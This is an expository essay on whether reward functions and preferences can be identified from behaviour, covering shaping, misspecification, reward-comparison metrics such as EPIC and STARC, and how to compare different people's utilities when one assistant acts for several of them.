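The student's 9 points for the trip out could be a reward for arriving at the library or for setting out from home. The two descriptions agree as long as every walk from home ends at the library. Suppose the path is closed, so every walk from home ends back at home. If the 9 points are for arriving, a failed walk earns nothing and she is still equally likely to set out or stay. If they are for setting out, she collects 9 points every hour and never loses 10 on the trip back, so the odds are about 8,000 to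 1 in favour of setting out.

Redistribution can cause even larger errors. If the bus starts to come 90% of the time, the first reward function still gives waiting an average reward of 2, but the second now gives it 0.9·102 − 0.1·98 = 82. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an observer knows the rewards only up to redistribution, then in any state where an action's transition probabilities have changed, its average reward in the new environment could be any number. If these probabilities have changed for every action in every state, any policy could be the best.

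That theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and the action, redistribution is no longer possible. But shaping is then no longer safe, because a reward for arriving at a state has to be replaced by a reward for setting out towards it, as in the student's case.

### Two discount factors or two environments

A second environment can also provide evidence. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study softmax behaviour with rewards that depend on the state and the action. They first describe every reward function that fits a given policy π:

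R(s, a) = λ·log π(a given s) + v(s) − γ·(average v of the next state)

For any function v from states to numbers, exactly one reward function produces π and has v as its value function, meaning the most the person can expect from each state onwards (counting the softmax model's bonus for varied behaviour). We can choose v freely because the policy supplies fewer numbers than there are rewards. With n states and k actions there are n·k rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n·(k − 1) numbers. For the student, that means four rewards and two numbers. Setting v to 0 at home and −10 in the library gives the shaped rewards from before, each lowered by 0.69.

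Every reward function that fits her behaviour is therefore a shaped one, with some potential d for the library and 0 for home, plus a constant. Suppose we observe a second student who has the same reward function and noise scale but a discount factor of 0.5. Going to the library earns her 0.9·d more than going home, but her future there is worth d less, which she discounts to 0.5·d. The library's net advantage is 0.4·d, so her odds of choosing it are e^(0.4·d) to 1. If she chooses it half the time, d is 0 and both students really are indifferent. If she chooses it 98% of the time, d is about 10.

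Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies identify that function up to an added constant, provided the two decision problems are different enough. The actions must affect what happens next in varied enough ways. If the students' choices had no influence on where they spent the next hour, a second discount factor would not help identify their reward function.

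The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of both policies, and the result is fragile when the agents differ only slightly. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 and d = 10, the second student would choose the library 52.5% of the time. We would need to watch about 1,600 choices for that rate to be even two standard errors from 50%. It is also hard to check that two people who differ in patience share the same rewards. Observing one person in two environments avoids that problem, as long as her rewards don't change with her surroundings.

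Recent work mostly extends these results to other settings or seeks ways to manage the remaining ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both finite and continuous states and actions. It finds that, for a fixed environment, the data determine the rewards except for shaping and changes to steps that have probability zero. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects the subject to econometrics, reports a 2022 proof that a reward function learned from sufficiently independent environments can transfer to new environments even when the data don't fully identify it.

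Another response is to pick one member of the family by convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two such normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how a constraint selects a single member. Setting v to 0 everywhere, for example, treats the first student as indifferent between home and the library, which is convenient for calculation but is not evidence that she is indifferent. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward function has a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries. This could be informative if real rewards have that structure.

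In games between several agents, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to recover a reward function under which the agents' best responses are roughly the same as under the true one. Even that can be impossible if the data come from a single fixed pair of policies.

### An unknown planner

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into behaviour. Without that knowledge, the same behaviour can have several explanations. Suppose a student with an exam next week watches television every evening. She may care more about television than about the exam, or care more about the exam but give in to temptation. She may also care about nothing and watch out of habit, or hate television and be so irrational that she always does what she likes least.

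Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as anything that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner p and a reward function R fit the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They point out that for any reward function, some planner fits π, since a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce π. More data can't help, because their argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. An assistant acting on this evidence can't rule out a reward function under which its regret, the reward it forgoes by not choosing the best policy, is at least half the worst possible.

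Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function, and argue that this favours the wrong answers. Any pair that fits can be run to produce π, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Three absurd pairs are barely longer than that program:

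- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else

A realistic pair is probably much longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic description also depends on judgments about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and even within one person over time.

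The same trick works on the student's real planner and reward function. If we reverse the sign of every reward and add an instruction to the planner to reverse them back, her behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes what she wants from its opposite.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the true pair would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but such a language would need the answer built into it. They restrict their claim to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few symbols. A better objection is that they give only informal arguments that the realistic pair is complex, and they label this part a conjecture. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on that conjecture.

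People also regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, such as which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what someone wants. On this view, asking the student what she wants would also help, but only if we assume that her answers tend to be true. The result therefore shows that an assumption about the person's rationality has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour, not that her preferences are unknowable.

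Researchers have tried several such assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues specify biases, such as discounting the near future too steeply, and infer their strength along with the person's preferences. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, but according to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team found significant practical difficulties with this approach.

### Wrong behavioural models

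No such model will describe people exactly, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine how far a person's policy can differ from each standard model before the inferred reward function is wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they also measure the size of the resulting error, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the rewards.

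This can happen with the student if the library's potential is 1,000 instead of 10 and her discount factor is 0.9. Her rewards are large but cancel exactly, so she still wanders at random. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.89 will conclude that she is indifferent, or that her rewards cancel at 0.89. But at 0.89 her actual rewards would favour the library by 900 − 890 = 10 points, enough to send her there more than 99.99% of the time. If the observer gives the inferred rewards to an assistant that also plans with 0.89, the assistant will treat the choice as unimportant, although with her actual rewards it would strongly favour the library.

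This example requires huge rewards that happen to cancel, and an observer who could rule them out in advance would make a much smaller mistake. Worst-case results like these don't show how large errors usually are. The available experiments are somewhat more encouraging. According to Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and confirmed that wrong models can lead to large errors, but found that the errors shrink as the models improve. But Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

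### Return or regret

The same problem arises when people compare short clips of behaviour. Developers usually assume that an annotator prefers the clip with the higher return, meaning the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that she instead prefers the clip with less regret. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [return + V*(end)]

where V* is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from then on. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both returns are −2. The first clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The return model therefore predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98% of comparisons will favour the first clip. Most people would surely prefer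 it.

The two models also differ when luck affects the outcome. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the return is high, but the regret is also high if buying the ticket was a bad decision. This is because the regret formula for uncertain outcomes measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, even when the annotator makes no mistakes. Comparisons based on return can fail in three ways. Without noise, they reveal only an order, as in the example with the prizes of 11 and 9. When clips have equal length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the comparisons, though it matters if episodes can end early. And when each clip is a single step, the comparisons carry no information about the discount factor. The more favourable result of Skalse and colleagues is consistent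 with this, because it allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths and assumes the discount factor is known.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips from a delivery game, in which the vehicle earns 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. The regret model predicted their choices better and led to policies that fitted human preferences better. But it assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely for tasks they don't understand. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to bring people's comparisons closer to the assumed model, for instance by training them or rewording the question.

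*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if annotators judge by regret while developers assume that they judge by return. The learned "reward" for an action is then its advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The best policies in that environment stay the same, because the advantage is the true reward after shaping with V* as the potential and averaging over next states, and neither change affects which policies are best. But V* depends on the environment. If walking into a locked gate used to waste a step, the learned function will still penalise that action after someone unlocks the gate, even if the quickest route now leads through it.

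### Comparing two learned reward functions

These ambiguities also make it hard to judge a learned reward function. Measuring how far its rewards are from the true ones doesn't work, because multiplying all rewards by 100 makes the difference large without changing any decision, and two reward functions with opposite signs can differ very little if all their rewards are tiny. Developers often train an agent on the learned rewards and see how well it does, but that tests only one environment, and a bad result may be caused by the training rather than the learned rewards.

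Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes shaping. It replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + γ·(average reward on leaving s′) − (average reward on leaving s) − γ·(average reward overall)

where the averages are over randomly drawn actions and states. For the student, with rewards for arriving, the average reward on leaving home is (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5, the average on leaving the library is (−1 − 10)/2 = −5.5, and the overall average is −0.5. The trip out becomes 9 − 0.9·5.5 − 4.5 + 0.9·0.5 = 0, and so do the other three steps. Her shaped rewards turn into the rewards of someone who doesn't care where she is.

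EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of steps. Changing a function's unit or adding a constant doesn't affect the correlation. The distance √((1 − ρ)/2) is 0 if the functions differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much one loses by optimising the wrong function, even in an untested environment, if the chosen steps cover those the agent will take.

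Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this limit depends on the overall size of the rewards, much of which may cancel out. They argue that the useful comparison is with the gap between the best and worst policies. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances remove redistribution as well as shaping, then divide each reward function by a measure of its size. The distance between two reward functions is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so that loss is small exactly when the distance is small. Over 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

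Estimates can be much less accurate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance to a reversed copy was 1.71, so the method still ranked the shaped copy as closer.

STARC is precise because it uses the transition probabilities, so its result applies to one environment. EPIC is meant to hold across environments, so it requires scores for steps that may never occur in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function can be inaccurate on such steps, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies comparisons when only a few possible steps have been sampled. A developer who knows which environment the agent will work in can use STARC with that environment's transition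 probabilities.

Both methods are designed to discard the unit. One version of STARC divides each reward function by the gap in value between its best and worst policies, which sets that gap to 1 for everyone. A distance of 0 between two people's reward functions therefore doesn't show that they care equally about which policy the agent follows.

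## Comparing the utilities of different people

The assistant that acts for Ana and Ben knows everything their choices can show about A, B and C, but it still has to pick one. Suppose it adds their utilities. Each person's scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let one unit of Ben's scale count as much as k units of Ana's.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
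| B | 0.6 | 0.7k | 0.6 + 0.7k |
| C | 0 | k | k |

A has the highest sum if k is below 4/7, B if k is between 4/7 and 2, and C if k is above 2. So the assistant should choose A if a unit of Ben's utility counts half as much as a unit of Ana's, B if they count equally, and C if Ben's counts three times as much.

Ana's and Ben's individual choices don't reveal k. Ana might give up A for Ben's sake, but that would show how much she cares about him, not how much he gains.

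Ana and Ben both prefer B to a coin toss between A and C, even though the toss might seem a fair way to settle their dispute. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, while B gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.7. The assistant can therefore reject the coin toss without comparing Ana's utilities with Ben's.

### Levels and gains

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. If he gives it to the friend who would enjoy it most, he is comparing gains in utility. He could also compare levels of utility by asking which friend is worse off to begin with, and that may be a different friend. He thinks most everyday comparisons are of gains.

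To add utilities, we only need to be able to compare people's gains. Suppose k is 1 and we add a constant b to all of Ben's utilities. Every sum rises by b, so B still has the highest sum. But the constant can change which option is selected by a rule that makes the worse-off person as well off as possible. If b is 0, the worse-off person gets 0 under A, 0.6 under B and 0 under C, so the rule selects B. If b is −5, Ben is worse off under all three options, and the rule selects C. If b is 5, Ana is worse off under all three, and the rule selects A.

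If utilities are on interval scales, comparing people's levels also determines how their gains compare. Suppose Ana is as well off with A as Ben is with C, and as well off with C as Ben is with A. The difference between her worst and best outcomes must then equal the difference between his, so k is 1. Harsanyi uses this argument to show that nobody who accepts interval-scale utilities can consistently accept comparisons of levels and reject comparisons of gains. Accepting comparisons of gains and rejecting comparisons of levels is consistent, though he sees little reason to do so.

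### What each comparison permits

Amartya Sen worked out in 1970 how the available comparisons of people's utilities limit the rules for ranking outcomes overall. He required a rule to give the same ranking for any two sets of numbers that describe the same facts about those utilities.

| What we can compare between people | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules this permits |
|---|---|---|
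| Nothing, and utilities are ordinal | A separate order-preserving change for each person | One person always decides |
| Nothing, and utilities are on interval scales | A separate unit and zero for each person | One person always decides |
| Levels only | One order-preserving change for everyone | Priority to the worst off |
| Gains only | One unit for everyone, a separate zero for each person | The sum |
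| Levels and gains | One unit and one zero for everyone | The sum, priority to the worst off, and mixtures of the two |

The last column assumes further conditions, which in the first row come from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. Arrow wanted a rule that turns any combination of individual rankings of three or more outcomes into a complete and transitive overall ranking. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the overall ranking must place it higher. The rule must also satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the overall ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

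Sen showed that measuring utility with gambles doesn't avoid this result as long as utilities remain incomparable between people, even though gambles reveal more than an order. When a rule compares A with B, independence lets it use Ana's utilities only for those two outcomes, 1 and 0.6. Her 0.6 for B is meaningful only in relation to C, which the rule can't use. Multiplying her utilities by 2.5 and subtracting 1.5 turns 1 and 0.6 into 1 and 0, which must count as the same information. Any gap between two outcomes can become any other gap in the same direction, so the rule can use only her order. Arrow's theorem therefore applies again, and a dictatorship would have the assistant choose A or C but not the compromise.

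If gains can be compared between people, however, a rule must rank outcomes by the utilitarian sum, provided it also treats people alike and ranks an outcome higher when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved this in 1977. The proof is short for two people. Say one outcome gives Ana 5 and Ben 2, and another gives her 3 and him 4. Because their zeros are arbitrary, we can subtract 3 from all of Ana's utilities and 2 from all of Ben's without changing the ranking. The outcomes now give them (2, 0) and (0, 2), which differ only in who gets what, so a rule that treats people alike must rank them equally. The same argument works for any two outcomes with the same sum, and it follows that a larger sum is always better.

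After the subtraction, nobody can tell who was worse off to begin with. The theorem therefore supports the sum only for someone who accepts that levels are unavailable or don't matter. Someone who wants to favour the worse-off person also needs to compare levels. Comparable levels alone permit a rule that favours the worst off, but also one that favours the best off, so choosing between them requires a separate judgment about fairness.

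### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi reached a sum from a different direction, without assuming that anyone can compare utilities. Suppose Ana's and Ben's rankings of gambles both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose the same is true of an overall ranking, which orders gambles by how good they are with everyone taken into account. The last assumption is a Pareto condition. If one gamble is at least as good as another for both people, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for one of them, it is better overall. Under these assumptions, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states for any finite population, a function of this form represents the overall ranking:

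W = α·u(Ana) + β·u(Ben) + c

The weights α and β are positive.

To see why, let W be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for the overall ranking. If Ana's expected utility is the same under two gambles, and so is Ben's, the Pareto condition makes the gambles equally good overall. The expected value of W therefore depends only on Ana's and Ben's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, Ana's expected utility is the average of what the two gambles give her, and the same is true of Ben's and of the expected value of W. So halfway between any two pairs of expected utilities, the expected value of W is halfway between its values at those pairs. A biased coin gives the corresponding weighted averages. W therefore rises at a constant rate as Ana's utility increases, and at a constant rate as Ben's does. These rates are α and β, and the Pareto condition makes them positive.

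The ratio β/α is the k we were looking for, but the theorem doesn't determine it. If a designer already thinks that A and C are equally good overall, α equals β and k is 1. If she thinks that A and B are equally good, k is 4/7. The theorem lets her derive k from her ranking, but if she has no ranking yet, it implies only that some positive k will describe whatever she decides. Greaves accepts this criticism. One can always write W without weights by choosing suitable units for Ana's and Ben's utilities, but choosing those units then amounts to choosing k.

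Some critics reject the assumptions. Suppose B is unavailable and A and C are equally good overall. Independence then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing A, although the coin would give Ben a chance. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that this was a reason not to impose the axiom on social choices. A common reply is that "A after a fair toss" and "A without one" are different outcomes, so the overall ranking can treat them differently. The Pareto condition is also less attractive when people agree only because their beliefs differ. Ana and Ben may both welcome a bet because each expects to win it, but they can't both be right. Philippe Mongin and d'Aspremont argued that people have authority over their tastes but not over matters of fact.

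### Is the sum a sum of well-being?

Harsanyi believed his theorem supported utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being. Sen objected that the theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure well-being even for one person. John Weymark later formalised the objection.

Suppose everyone agrees that moving Ana from C to A improves her life as much as moving Ben from A to C improves his, so k is 1. Suppose also that B gives each of them only 0.4 of that improvement, and that their answers of 0.6 and 0.7 were higher because they dislike risk. Total well-being is then 1 under A, 0.8 under B and 1 under C, so B is the worst choice. But adding their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities gives 1, 1.3 and 1, which makes B the best choice.

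Someone who maximised total well-being here would prefer the coin toss between A and C to B, although Ana and Ben would both prefer B. Sen could respect their shared preference by accepting that social choices should follow Harsanyi's formula, while denying that the formula adds up well-being. Perhaps the right choice depends on well-being in some other way, for instance by giving more weight to gains for people who have little of it. Harsanyi replied that Sen would then be acting as a utilitarian and disguising it with his choice of words, which he called a "camouflage operation".

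Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. John Broome and Mathias Risse later defended Harsanyi using the formal theory of measurement. Weymark (2005) concedes in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still thinks their defence is inadequate.

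Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" had a precise enough meaning for him to get it wrong. She imagines people storing cubic packages, one of whom asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but the question has no answer until someone decides whether "twice as big" refers to length, area or volume. In her view, the early utilitarians similarly left open how much better one life is than another, so Harsanyi could settle the matter by adopting the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, though he should have presented this as a proposal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature, whose numbers could only be used to rank things from colder to hotter until the science of heat gave meaning to the differences between them.

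This reply is persuasive if no other scale is a better candidate for measuring well-being. Greaves finds only a few candidates that can be defined without reference to gambles, and each depends on assumptions that may be false. But her argument is about how B compares with A and C for one person, so even if she is right, the assistant still has no value for k.

### Scepticism, and money as a substitute

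Early in the twentieth century, many economists thought they could compare different people's utilities scientifically. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* gives their favourite argument. The argument was that an extra dollar is worth less to a person as her income rises, so a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and taxing the rich to help the poor increases total utility. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins pointed out that a premise about one person at different incomes doesn't support a conclusion about two people. Nothing economists observe rules out the possibility that a particular rich man gets more utility from every dollar than a particular poor man does.

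Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, adds that Robbins considered such comparisons purely normative, without scientific content, but still thought that normative analysis had an important place in economics. Many economists were stricter and recommended only changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. In the example of Ana and Ben, this rule excludes the coin toss but cannot choose among A, B and C, because moving from any one of them to another makes somebody worse off.

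Others used money as a common unit. One such approach, described in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009), recommends a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Suppose Ana would pay at most €100 to have A instead of C, and Ben would pay at most €1,000 to have C instead of A. If a euro counts the same for both, k is 10 and the assistant should choose C. But if Ben is so much richer that a euro means only a tenth as much to him, k is 1 and it should choose B. Pivato objects that this approach favours the rich, who tend to value an extra dollar less. Correcting for that requires knowing what a euro is worth to Ben compared with Ana, which was the original question.

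Harsanyi argues that sceptics confuse difficulty with meaninglessness. We know other people's minds only indirectly and often misjudge them, especially when their background is very different from ours, but a judgment that can be mistaken is not meaningless. He allows that we may be unable to make some comparisons. If a group claims to get great pleasure from a kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may never find out whether they enjoy it or deceive themselves. Still, few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. This answers the claim that we can't know enough to compare utilities, but a sceptic who thinks there is nothing to be mistaken about would still need to be told what fact a correct comparison states.

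### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi's own account begins with an impartial observer who has an equal chance of turning out to be Ana or Ben, so she has a selfish reason to care about both. If she ranks gambles by expected utility, she values A at ½·1 + ½·0 and C at ½·0 + ½·k. If she is indifferent between A and C, k is 1. John Rawls thought that people behind such a veil of ignorance would protect themselves against the worst position instead of maximising expected utility.

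The observer needs unusual preferences, such as preferring to be Ana with A over being Ben with C. She imagines having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Economists call these extended preferences. If everyone had the same extended preferences, those preferences could provide an agreed standard for comparing people's utilities.

Harsanyi argued that people's extended preferences should agree. Let R(Ben) list everything about Ben's genes, upbringing and experience that explains why his utilities differ from other people's. Then Ben's utility in a given position is

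u(Ben) = V(Ben's position, R(Ben))

Ana's utility is the same function V of her own position and R(Ana). By assumption, R(Ana) and R(Ben) account for every difference between Ana and Ben, so V must be the same for everyone. Nobody knows V's exact form, and Harsanyi says people have to use their own imperfect estimates.

Broome objects that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose Ana grew up among musicians and Ben among farmers. They compare two complete lives, that of a poor musician who loves music and that of a prosperous farmer who loves farming. Ana may prefer the musician's life and Ben the farmer's, even though they have exactly the same two lives in mind, including the musician's and the farmer's characters. Ana's and Ben's upbringings cause the disagreement but are not part of either life. Adding Ana's upbringing to the descriptions would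 only give her different lives to compare.

We could instead take V to measure how satisfied the person living each life would be, and then V might well be the same for everyone. But this assumes that satisfaction comes in amounts we can compare between people, and extended preferences were supposed to explain how such comparisons are possible.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think that extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person and being another, make more sense than critics have supposed. But they conclude that such preferences are not a promising basis for comparison. If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them into one ranking, and in a second paper Greaves and Lederman show that this leads to a problem like Arrow's. They recommend that defenders look for methods of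 combination that violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, concludes that if preferences were our only source of information about well-being, we could not compare different people's well-being at all. He considers this absurd, so he rejects the view that preferences are the only source.

Matthew Adler keeps extended preferences but drops the idea of becoming someone else. According to Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, one of Adler's reasons is that an observer born in 1980 can't become someone born in the first century BC without ceasing to be herself. Another is that the observer may not be selfish. If she cares equally about everyone in a society, she may not mind whether she earns $20,000 or $100,000 in it, since the society is the same either way, but that doesn't make the people with those incomes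 equally well off. In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, Adler therefore asks what the observer would want for each person out of sympathy for that person alone. This avoids both problems, but sympathetic observers can disagree too. An observer may even overrule the person she sympathises with, since Adler does not require her to treat that person's preferences as decisive.

The philosopher Donald Davidson offered a different argument. He held that we can interpret someone's behaviour only by attributing attitudes much like our own to her, so interpreting people already involves comparing them. Gandjour reports Ruth Weintraub's objection that this would at most make us give everyone a utility scale of the same length. It wouldn't show that Ana and Ben want their favourite outcomes equally strongly. Mauro Rossi responds that we must also believe that people would form the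 same attitudes in the same circumstances. Gandjour points out that a full account must also compare people in different circumstances, where comparisons matter most.

### Comparisons as ethical judgments

Robbins thought that comparisons express values, but someone who agrees with him can still make comparisons. The economist Peter Hammond treats them as ethical judgments about whose interests should have priority, not as measurements. On this view, someone who says that Ben would gain more from C than Ana would from A means roughly that it would be right to satisfy Ben at Ana's expense.

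The obvious difficulty is circularity, because if "Ben would gain more" means that he should get his way, it can't also be the reason he should. Such a comparison can still be useful, because one judgment can commit the designer to others. Suppose she has no view about B but decides that it would be equally right to give Ana A or Ben C. By Harsanyi's theorem, this judgment makes k equal to 1 and commits her to B. If she finds that unacceptable, she must revise her first judgment or give up one of the theorem's assumptions. But another designer could begin with a different judgment and be just as consistent, so this approach needs someone with the authority to judge.

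### Noticeable steps and brain states

For a comparison to be factual and not depend on anyone's values, people need to share some unit. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, and Ng defends this proposal in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Suppose going from C to A would give Ana 30 barely noticeable improvements, and going from A to C would give Ben 20. If every improvement counts equally, k is 20/30, or about 0.67, and the assistant should choose B.

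The counts that Edgeworth's proposal needs may be hard to obtain, and they require happiness to come in a finite number of steps. A more serious objection is that the proposal gives people with finer perception more weight in every decision, although noticing an improvement is different from caring about it. A wine taster can distinguish dozens of wines that all taste the same to her guest, but good wine may not matter more to her.

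The proposal is also close to the idea of using an annotator's noise as the unit of her utility. A difference counts as noticeable if she identifies the better option three times out of four. In the Bradley–Terry model, such a difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, times her noise scale. If Ben becomes twice as noisy because he is tired, he passes through only 10 noticeable steps instead of 20. Then k falls to a third and the assistant switches from B to A, although Ben wants C as much as before.

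Another possibility is that happiness depends on some measurable quantity in the brain. Greaves mentions the firing rate of a certain type of neuron and the concentration of a hormone. If C raised Ben's firing rate by 60 per second and A raised Ana's by 40, k would be 1.5. Nobody knows yet whether the brain contains a quantity like this. If it does, researchers will still have to decide whether to use the rate itself or, say, its logarithm, and whether having more of these neurons should make a person count for more. They could test their choice against comparisons of happiness that they already trust, but then the measurements would depend on those comparisons and only extend them.

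Both proposals also assume that what matters is how people feel. Ana may prefer A because it would help her sister, even if Ana would never hear about it. A brain scan would then show no gain for Ana, but the assistant was supposed to act on her preferences.

### Rough comparisons

These objections apply mainly to exact comparisons, which many decisions don't require. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer without knowing exactly how much weight to give each person's utility. Sen allowed a range of weights and called one outcome better than another only if its weighted sum of utilities was higher for every choice of weights in the range.

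Suppose we know only that k for Ana and Ben is between 0.8 and 1.5. B has the highest sum throughout that range, so the assistant should choose B, and a more precise estimate of k would make no difference. If the range is instead 0.5 to 1.5, A is best when k is below 4/7 and B is best when k is above it, so the assistant can rule out C but can't choose between A and B.

Pivato develops this idea using an incomplete ranking instead of numbers. He describes a person by a physical state, such as her health and wealth, and a psychological state, which includes her personality, beliefs and desires. The ranking orders some combinations of these states from better to worse. It must agree with each person's own preferences among physical states. It must also allow some comparisons between people with any two psychological states. However well or badly off one person is, some physical state would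 make the other at least as well off, and some physical state would make the other no better off. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are dying of haemorrhagic fever, Zara is clearly better off. If their circumstances are similar, the ranking may not determine who is better off.

The ranking may have gaps because we know only part of a true, complete ranking, or because there is no fact about who is better off when two people are nearly level. Pivato's approach works with either interpretation. When he extends it to gambles, a set of utility functions can often represent the incomplete ranking, just as it can represent one person's incomplete preferences. One society is then at least as good as another if its average expected utility is at least as high according to every function in the set. Pivato shows that even very weak assumptions about how people's utilities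 compare can rule out most of the outcomes that remain when we make no comparisons.

He points to decisions in which people expect to change as evidence that they can make such comparisons. Someone considering therapy, an education or an addictive drug has to compare the lives of future selves with different desires. Many people also remember having different tastes, and can say whether they enjoy playing the piano more now than they did as teenagers. If these judgments are sound, people already compare somewhat different minds, and it would be surprising if they could do this only within their own lives. A sceptic can reply that we remember being our past selves, whereas we have no such link to strangers. But memory doesn't help with future selves either, and people still seem able to choose among those with some success.

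Even someone who only puts k between 0.8 and 1.5 has to rely on some of the evidence that the earlier proposals use, such as how people behave, what they say and how similar they are. But several flawed methods may support the same range even if none of them can justify a single number. For Ana and Ben, noticeable steps (20 against 30) gave k = 0.67, corrected willingness to pay gave 1, and firing rates (60 against 40) gave 1.5. All three values favour B. If B were a less valuable compromise, the methods could favour different options. For example, if B were worth 0.5 to each of them, it could at most tie for the highest sum, and the assistant's choice between A and C would depend on whether k is below or above 1.

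## Learning one objective from many people

The assistant that acts for Ana and Ben has a record of who gave which answer. Developers of reward models usually ignore who made each comparison and pool the comparisons from many annotators. They then fit a single score to each response, as if one person had made all the choices. When annotators disagree, the scores are a compromise that depends on the fitting method.

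### What a single reward model learns

Suppose 60% of annotators like response A best, then B, then C, while the other 40% like B best, then C, then A. A majority prefers A to each of its rivals. But if the annotators choose without error and compare all pairs equally often, a reward model trained on their choices gives B the highest score. The model ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. A beats either rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so it beats a randomly drawn rival 70% of the time.

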